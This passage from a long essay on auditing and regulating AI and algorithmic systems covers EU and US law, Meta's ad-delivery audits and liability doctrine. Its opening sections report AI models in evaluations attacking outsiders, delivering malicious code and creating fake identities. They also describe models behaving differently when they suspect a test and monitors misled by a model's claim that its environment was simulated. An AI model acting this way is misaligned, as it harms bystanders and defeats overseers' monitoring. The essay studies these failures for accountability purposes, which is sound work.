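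In another case in 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no connection with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this case and incidents involving Meta's and Google's models as evidence that the problem affects several developers.

### What training may have rewarded

The replays show what Mythos 5 did under different conditions, but not how it came to give the maintainer so little weight. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's behaviour. If the grader checks only whether the model found the flag, harming a software maintainer doesn't lower the score.

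Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, regardless of the evidence. They call their support for this relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic found only limited support for the idea in its own training records. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training exercises don't directly reward biased reasoning, but this doesn't explain where it came from.

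### Benchmarks that count harm to bystanders

Most agent benchmarks measure whether the agent completed its task, but an agent can complete its task and still harm other people. The coding agents in VeriHarm-Bench, for example, finished nearly all their tasks but often did harm while doing them.

The institute has built a larger test of harm to third parties, with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise names a permitted target and starts the model from a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers record how far the model goes in attacking someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning in the runs where it refrained.

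| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
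| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is much less reassuring. It mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, and a more capable model might not. Consistent with this worry, the rates for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model reached its text limit before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

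The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In the replays of the July incident, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, though it never delivered malicious code in the 100 exercises. In Anthropic's own simulation, an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in about 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in the institute's test. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, so the ranking seems more reliable than any single percentage.

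The institute's figures cover harmful steps but not solved exercises, so they can't show whether a model that leaves outsiders alone does worse at its task. A tester looking for an available alternative would want to know this.

### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test can make the results look either too bad or too good. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than it would in real use.

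GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. In 89% of the institute's runs, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. This makes its 32% rate hard to interpret, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way. Similarly, the newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

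The second problem is that Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the apparent improvement since Mythos 5 came from better alignment. The newer Claude models attacked much less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. In the institute's 100 exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards.

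Newer models may make this even harder. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

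Replays could help measure whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, by making the test more or less obvious while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so any difference in Claude's behaviour would also depart from what its developer intended. However, the method can't include a real situation, because that would put people at risk.

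A model's statement that it is in a simulation does little to excuse its actions. Mythos 5 generated such a statement while attacking a real maintainer, and OpenAI found that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Such statements can also mislead the monitors that developers use to detect harm. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, using the model's reasoning as input, and they missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. The model's reasoning had led them to classify the environment as simulated and the upload as causing no real harm.

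## What regulators can demand and how they use it

The UK AI Security Institute could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had the model's records and could run the model again. Someone testing a company's feed or route planner usually can't see the system's records or rerun it. They depend on what the company publishes, what they can observe from outside, and what a regulator can make the company hand over.

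### What each kind of access makes possible

The table runs from the easiest access to get to the hardest, using the planner as the example.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it helps most to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Advertising claims, published reports, routes anyone can look up | The objective the company states |
| Test accounts | Recommended routes for chosen addresses and times | The realised objective, and whether a given outcome changes the planner's behaviour |
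| Platform data | How many real drivers took each route | The size of the effect |
| Internal experiments | Results for each version the company tried | The effect, and alternatives the company rejected |
| Objective function and code | The formula that scores routes and the data it uses | The specified objective, means versus side effects, and new alternatives |

Records of internal experiments are probably the most underrated evidence regulators can demand. Suppose the planner's company once tried a version that counted homes, and dropped it because it saved 2% less time. The record would show that an alternative existed, how much less time it saved and who rejected it. Without the record, a tester would have to build the alternative from scratch.

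Regulators who get the harder kinds of access still need the easier ones. The scoring formula doesn't show how many cars went down the street. Even complete access to the company's data won't show how long residents waited in their driveways if the company never measured it.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators unusually broad powers over feeds. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles matter most here.

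Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and public health, children, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Some of these include harm to people the system's objective leaves out. For example, a feed that distorts an election affects citizens who have never opened the app. Google Maps is on the EU's list of very large platforms, but blocked driveways would not fit easily into any of the four groups.

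Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, which can include changing its algorithms. Under Article 37, the company must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and an explanation of how the company designed and tested its algorithms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also get data to study systemic risks. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

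### Findings on addictive and harmful design

In 2026, the European Commission began using Articles 34 and 35 against the design of feeds. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission's evidence included Meta's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to repeated requests for information. The Commission says that Meta disregarded information about how long children used the apps at night, and that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools.

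The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Only the last of these would change the system's specified objective, while the others would limit how far the system can pursue it.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* followed on 6 November. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar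 feeds.

None of these findings is final. The companies can see the evidence and reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Even a final decision would establish only that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, not how much harm the feed had caused. This makes the rules easier to enforce, because the Commission doesn't have to run a six-month experiment to win, but it also leaves room for dispute about what the law requires. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. Article 35 doesn't ban autoplay or any other specific feature, so the parties will probably argue about how much engagement a platform must give up to reduce a given harm, just as Upstart and its monitor argued about how much accuracy to give up.

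### "Objective" or "effect" in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

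The word "or" matters because it lets a regulator skip the hardest part of the test, which is proving what a system was for. Proof of what it did may be enough. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the provider need not have intended the harm. Purpose still matters, though, because the word "purposefully" applies to the manipulative techniques. A company whose chatbot learned during training to manipulate people could argue that nobody intended it to, and it's unclear how courts would rule.

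Proving an effect also requires showing what the person would have decided without the system. This is especially difficult for a chatbot that someone has used for months. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but is unlikely to prevent the harm from long, manipulative conversations. For example, a therapy chatbot might reinforce a user's low mood through hundreds of exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will help much, because some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust in it.

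The ban would matter for the planner only in unusual cases, because correctly reporting that the residential street is four minutes faster isn't manipulation. Reporting a fake road closure to push drivers on to that street would be deceptive, and the residents could count as victims if the harm was significant.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, but for models already on the market then, they have until August 2027 to comply. They must document what the model is "designed to optimise for", which is close to a legal duty to write down the specified objective. A similar duty will apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules were due in August 2026, but the revised timetable postpones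 them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### American orders and settlements

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly assessments. The closest federal power over consumer platforms is probably section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it asked seven companies that run AI companion chatbots how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. Those questions cover both the objective and the effect, but such an inquiry usually ends in a report. The FTC has to bring a separate case to force a company to change. Such cases have sometimes led to strong remedies, including orders to delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

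*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the rule that lenders must give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. This explains a single decision to the applicant, but doesn't show what the lender was optimising or whether a fairer model was available. Guidance for banks comes closer to showing this, because it recommends documenting a model's design choices and assumptions, and having independent staff with enough influence to challenge them.

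States obtained the largest recent remedy. Deese (2026) reports in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that the platforms had harmed and addicted children. According to ComplexDiscovery, 33 states had sued in 2023, 29 went to trial on 18 August 2026, and 51 attorneys general joined the settlement. The case was over by 26 August.

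Under Meta's settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change. They also lose access between midnight and 6 a.m. and get no push notifications during school hours. Meta must also offer a feed that isn't personalised. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects comparisons with the 1998 tobacco settlement because cigarettes don't collect data on their users or keep evolving.

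These measures take effect without years of argument over preliminary findings, and they are much easier to check than a promise to make a recommender "less engagement-oriented". But they don't change what the default feed optimises during the two hours it is available. The EU has asked for that change but has not yet got it.

### Facebook's advertising system

In one case, an outside audit was followed by a lawsuit that led to numerical limits on an algorithm. A second outside audit then examined whether the limits worked.

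An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Facebook's system then decides which of those people see it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether the second stage excluded people the advertiser had wanted to reach. They had no inside access, so they spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads of their own. They kept the targeting identical and varied the content or the budget.

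The audiences differed widely. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. Among housing ads with the same targeting and budget, some reached an audience that was over 72% Black and others reached one that was about 51% Black.

The researchers also found two causes, one of which was competition between advertisers. With identical ads, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. Small budgets lose the auctions for users who are in greater demand among advertisers, so the audience can skew male even if nobody prefers men.

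The other cause was Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. To isolate it, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images over 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square while the software could still read the picture. Facebook still showed the ads to significantly different audiences depending on the hidden image. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's automatic classification of the images must have caused much of the skew.

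Facebook's stated aim was to show people the ads most relevant to them, and the system was arguably doing that. But the advertisers had asked for a neutral audience and didn't get one. The audit could not determine whether the system used race and sex directly or used other data that correlate with them, because finding out requires internal access.

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's page on the case, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics the Fair Housing Act protects. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegation. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, gave up one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

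### The variance limits and what they missed

The new system compares the people who saw a housing ad with those who could have seen it. For each group, the eligible share is its share of all the ad views on Meta in the past 30 days by people who fit the advertiser's targeting. The delivered share is the group's share of views of this particular ad. The variance is

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

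with the sum running over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the ad's views are 40% by men and 60% by women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. When the variance is too high, the system changes the ad's bids in the auctions to bring the two shares closer.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on how many ads must stay within each limit. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the independent reviewer, Guidehouse, covers May to August 2024. These are its results for housing ads with more than 1,000 views.

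| Limit | Share of ads required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match does not verify the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's sampling and its method of estimating race from surnames and postcodes, using synthetic data, and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group.

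*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to meet the targets without helping anyone. Because the formula counts views rather than people, a system could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and still get a perfect score. The targets also count each ad equally, regardless of how many views it gets. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave the largest 19% unadjusted and still meet the 81% target for race. The formula also permits the levelling down that Thomsen criticises, since showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group reduces the variance without helping anyone else.

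Imana and colleagues then tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The test is partly circular because the researchers couldn't observe the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average of the adjusted ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target. Even so, a hair-product ad and a golf ad are very unlikely to have reached such similar audiences by chance.

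Along with the improvement, the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand cost 12% more. In four of six pairs that the researchers examined by group, fewer people saw the ad in both groups. The researchers also tried simply splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. This showed that the settlement's goal didn't require the loss of reach, and the outside team needed only the tools available to any advertiser to show it.

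Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Imana and colleagues ran the same hair-product ad under different labels. Its audience was 43–44% Black when they declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60–65% with the system off. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests the system worked much better where Meta had binding targets.

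According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, no court now requires Meta to stay within the limits. An extension seems unlikely, given how far the federal government has retreated from disparate impact.

### An audit as a statistical test

Any audit based on samples can find a violation where there was none or miss a real one. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) propose an audit that explicitly limits the chance of the first error. It applies to rules requiring a platform to treat two kinds of user similarly, such as a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 shouldn't depend on a user's politics.

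The auditor invents two users who differ only in their politics, obtains a feed for each, and estimates from each feed the settings that would have produced it. The platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ × I × (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²(1 − f)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates, m is the number of posts in each feed, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a feed reveals its settings. The auditor sets the last term, which comes from the chi-squared distribution, by choosing the false-alarm rate f.

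Suppose each article gets a score for how favourably it treats vaccination, and scores within a feed have a standard deviation of 1. The test then measures the gap between the two feeds' average scores. The last column shows how often the audit would clear a platform whose true gap is 0.3.

| Articles per feed | False-alarm rate | Gap that fails the audit | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.39 | 68% |
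| 50 | 1% | 0.52 | 86% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.20 | 15% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.26 | 34% |

Cen and Shah cap false alarms because a regulator shouldn't spend money pursuing innocent companies. But with 50 articles, a platform that passes may well be breaking the rule, and lowering the false-alarm rate makes missed violations more likely. The only way to reduce both errors is to collect more data. The cap applies to each pair of users separately, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about five failures from a platform that fully complies. It therefore makes sense to allow a few.

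With enough data, even a trivial difference fails the test. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) addresses this with a tolerant test, which passes differences below one threshold and fails those above a second, higher one.

The auditor needs no access to code or real users and can repeat the audit whenever the algorithm changes. Cen and Shah also define the cost of a rule as the platform's best possible score without it minus its best possible score with it. The cost is zero if the rule permits at least one of the platform's highest-scoring feeds, so asking whether a rule has zero cost is another form of the available-alternative question.

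Cen and Shah show that a platform can often keep its score and still pass the audit by making feeds more varied. In the vaccination example, doubling the spread of scores within each feed doubles the gap that the audit allows. They welcome this because it encourages platforms to show people a range of views. It could also be a loophole, since a platform could add extreme articles on both sides without changing the average gap.

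A more serious limitation for outsiders is that the audit only compares how the system treats different users. A feed that showed everyone the same self-harm videos would pass, and so would a route planner that sent rich and poor drivers alike down the residential street.

### Making platforms publish what they optimise

Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato argue in *Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2023) that regulators should require platforms to publish the operating metrics they use to allocate users' attention, along with details of how they make money from it. They worry that growing platforms can use their control over what people see to extract more from users, suppliers and advertisers. Ordinary company accounts report the revenue but give little information about the free service that produces it.

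Publishing these figures should take little extra work, because companies already calculate them to run their products. It would also reveal less to competitors than publishing source code. Several years of figures could show when a platform began to favour revenue over its users' interests, which a single audit would miss. They would also give testers evidence of the specified objective from before any dispute began.

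Published metrics have weaknesses too. A company that knows outsiders are watching a number may improve only that number. It can also publish only what it measures, so the planner's metrics would cover minutes saved but not effects on driveways. To protect outsiders, a disclosure rule would have to require some measurements the company has no commercial reason to make.

### Gaming, self-assessment and secrecy

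Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A platform could similarly behave differently for accounts that look like an auditor's, and newer AI models may change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test, even if nobody planned it. The best defence is probably to make audits hard to recognise by testing without warning, and to compare the results with data from real users. An auditor could also use Cen and Shah's test to compare the feeds of two accounts that are identical except that one looks like an auditor's.

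A company can also pass an audit honestly but defeat its purpose by improving only what the audit measures. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and guarding against levelling down.

Self-assessment is harder to fix. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on Metcalf and colleagues, observes that when only developers use information about their systems, they produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it. Under the DSA, companies write the risk assessments that the European Commission later reads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission says the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Frankness can also hurt a company. Martin reports that TikTok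 had identified some of the issues behind the November finding in its own assessments, and a cautious lawyer might therefore advise saying less in the next one. Regulators could counter this by treating an obvious omission more severely than a risk the company admitted and was working on.

Audits help only if the auditor is independent of the company. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Companies also choose their own auditors under the DSA. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on the industry. The Commission already charges the largest platforms a fee for supervising them.

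Companies can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request on this ground, but it must propose another way to provide the data. It can also remove confidential material from the reports it publishes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since spammers would benefit from knowing exactly how a feed ranks posts. But platforms can share information with the regulator without making it public, and researchers can work with sensitive data on a secure system that prevents copying. Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues showed that heavily anonymised data are a poor substitute.

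## What courts ask and what proof they accept

The European Commission can win a case against a platform by showing that it assessed a risk badly. Someone who sues the platform for compensation has to prove more, because she must connect her own harm to something the company did wrong. Evidence that a system departed from its objective can help show that the company did wrong, but how much it helps depends on the kind of claim, and sometimes it helps the company instead.

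### What a mismatch adds to each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | What the claimant must show | What a mismatch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrongdoing | The company wanted the harm, or knew it was practically certain | Usually a defence, since the company was aiming for something else |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable one would | Proof that something went wrong, but not that reasonable care would have prevented it |
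| Defective design | A reasonable alternative would have been safer | Very little, because the comparison is with another design |
| Agency | The company gave the task to someone acting for it | Very little, because disobedience is rarely a defence |

Suppose the planner's company wanted to keep traffic off residential streets, but an error in its data put 300 cars an hour on one of them. The mismatch between the company's goal and the result is good evidence that it didn't intend the traffic. Intent is easier to prove when a system did exactly what its makers wanted. But the company's defence weakens once it knows the cars are using the street every morning, because the law can treat a practically certain result as intended.

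Negligence compares the company with a reasonable one. Some American courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. If a fix to the planner costs £20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £300,000 crash from 12% to 2%, it prevents an expected loss of £30,000 a year. That is more than the fix costs, so leaving it out is negligent, whatever the company was trying to do. A stated aim can still be evidence of foresight, because a company that wrote "protect residential streets" in its launch criteria can't claim it never thought about the residents.

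Design claims mostly depend on whether there was a reasonable alternative, but American product law also recognises manufacturing defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker designed, even if the maker took all possible care. The usual example is a cracked bottle. A model that learned the wrong goal in training seems to fit this definition, since nobody designed it to have that goal. But every copy of the model has the same fault, and courts normally treat a fault in every unit as a matter of design. It's unclear whether they would treat the model's fault as a manufacturing defect, but if they did, proving that its goal differed from the intended one would establish most of the claimant's case.

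In agency law, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee causes on the job, even if the employee ignored instructions. Companies have tried to disclaim responsibility for software in ways they could not for staff. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, though it treated the case as one of careless advice rather than agency.

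### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should stop looking for a state of mind in AI systems. Many areas of law, including criminal law and parts of defamation and copyright, make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability by using a program instead of an employee.

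Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI programs as agents that create risks on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them, and holding those people to objective standards. Under existing standards of this kind, the law can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or make them pay for harm regardless of how careful they were. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with a program.

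A reasonable care standard is attractive for people outside the objective, such as the residents, who would not have to show whether the blocked driveways were a means or a side effect, only that a careful company would have prevented them. The presumption that companies intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions is harder to accept, because almost every harm from a widely used system is foreseeable to somebody. Courts that applied it strictly would find that companies intended nearly all of their side effects. Reasonable care seems the better standard, although courts still have to work out what it means for products with few settled safety practices.

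### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also reject legal personhood for AI, but they want courts to examine how the system works and use this as evidence about the people behind it. They pair each of three features of a system with something courts look for in people:

- goal-directedness, as a proxy for intent
- predictive processing, as a proxy for foresight
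- safety architecture, as a proxy for the standard of care

A causal graph then links these features to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, so that a court can divide responsibility among them.

In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and each human has a defence. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and didn't know about the copying, while the developer can say the product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang also worry about the opposite problem, in which all the blame falls on whoever was nearest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver.

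The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 is a useful test case. The model pursued the flag persistently and could recognise the harm to the maintainer when asked, but the institute had switched off the usual safeguards. The third feature therefore directs attention to the people who ran the exercise, whereas someone arguing about whether the model "intended" the attack might consider only the model and its developer.

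The weak point is inferring what developers foresaw from what their system could predict, because a model may be able to predict a harm that its developers never considered. Here too, developers could avoid creating such evidence by building a system that predicts less, but courts could treat a failure to predict obvious harms as a gap in the safeguards.

### Doubts about opaque models

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, is more pessimistic about existing law. If even a neural network's developer can't explain its decisions, tests of intent and causation could both fail, because a claimant will struggle to show what the system was optimising for and the developer can plausibly say that the result was unforeseeable.

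Bathaee favours a sliding scale for proving intent and causation. If people supervise a transparent system, the ordinary tests apply. The more opaque and autonomous the system is, the less the claimant should have to prove. He rejects a transparency requirement because engineers may be unable to meet it, and strict liability because it could keep small companies out of the market.

The problem of intent now looks smaller. A tester can make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes its behaviour, without understanding its internal workings. Hilbert's five layers provide another answer, since people choose an opaque system's objective even if they can't explain its individual decisions. In the largest cases so far, claimants have relied on evidence about the companies' conduct, which doesn't require interpreting a neural network.

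Bathaee's doubts are more serious when someone challenges a single decision. A job applicant may be able to show that a model rejects older people more often, but not why it rejected her. His sliding scale would help her, but it would also make some companies liable for decisions that had nothing to do with age.

### Claims by users

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* was the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using social media as a teenager had caused addiction, anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence had played a large part in harming her. It awarded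 her $3 million in compensation and, because it also found "malice, oppression, or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages.

Under California law, malice in this sense can include a wilful and conscious disregard for people's safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone. The claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, written by the plaintiff's own lawyers, the judge upheld this finding against Meta. She also accepted, by their account, that Instagram's design was a substantial factor in the harm and that Meta had failed to warn young users.

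The plaintiff said the companies had designed features such as infinite scroll to drive addiction. Her complaint was that the products worked as intended, so she did not need to show a mismatch between their effects and the companies' objectives. Documents about a company's objectives help in such a case because they show what it was willing to put at risk.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, so the legal rulings in this case are not final.

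The appeals matter partly because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Kuhl decided that the law doesn't cover a platform's own design choices. According to American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content.

The line between design and content is hard to apply when testing a feed. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the videos are about, so an experiment that removes it clearly tests a design choice. An experiment that reranks the feed also changes which posts people see, so the company can attribute any effect to the posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court avoided this problem by treating TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Hilbert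 notes that appeals courts disagree on this question and that the Supreme Court has not resolved it.

Calling recommendations the platform's own expression also gives the platform a possible free speech defence. Hilbert describes one possible reply: a company training a model, unlike a speaker, doesn't know what the model will produce. If courts accepted this, an AI company could lose both protections. The rule seems difficult to apply, though, since newspapers print letters and broadcasters air live programmes that their owners haven't seen in advance.

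### New Mexico's two cases

States can bring claims that individuals can't. New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta drew on accounts that investigators set up to pose as children, a version of the test accounts that auditors use. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a jury found Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health and returned a $375 million verdict. In August 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and take measures to protect its youngest users.

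The second sum came from a claim for public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, reports that the money will fund a programme on young people's mental health. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the combined $942 million equals less than six days of profit, though it is a large sum for a state of about two million people.

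Public nuisance is probably the closest thing in American law to a claim designed for people whom the system's objective leaves out. The state sues on behalf of everyone affected, whether or not they use the product, and asks the court to stop the harm as well as award money. Calvert (2026) objects in *Lessons from New Mexico* that such cases let judges force design changes on services whose business is speech. The concern is reasonable, because a judge who orders a change to a feed also changes what people read. It would be weaker for a route planner, whose recommendations have little to do with public debate.

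The state also won a separate consumer-protection case. A jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about matters such as privacy, hate speech and misinformation, and counted 43,899,720 wilful violations of state law (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). At up to $5,000 each, the penalties could have reached $219 billion. In October 2026, the judge set them at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

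This claim depends on a mismatch more directly than the others do, because the wrong was the difference between what Meta told the public and what was true. It also avoids most of the argument about causation, since the state can penalise a company for misleading people without proving that each false statement made somebody ill. But this kind of claim protects outsiders only if the company said something about them, so a company that never promised its planner would protect residential streets hasn't misled anyone if the planner fails to do so.

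### Claims by outsiders

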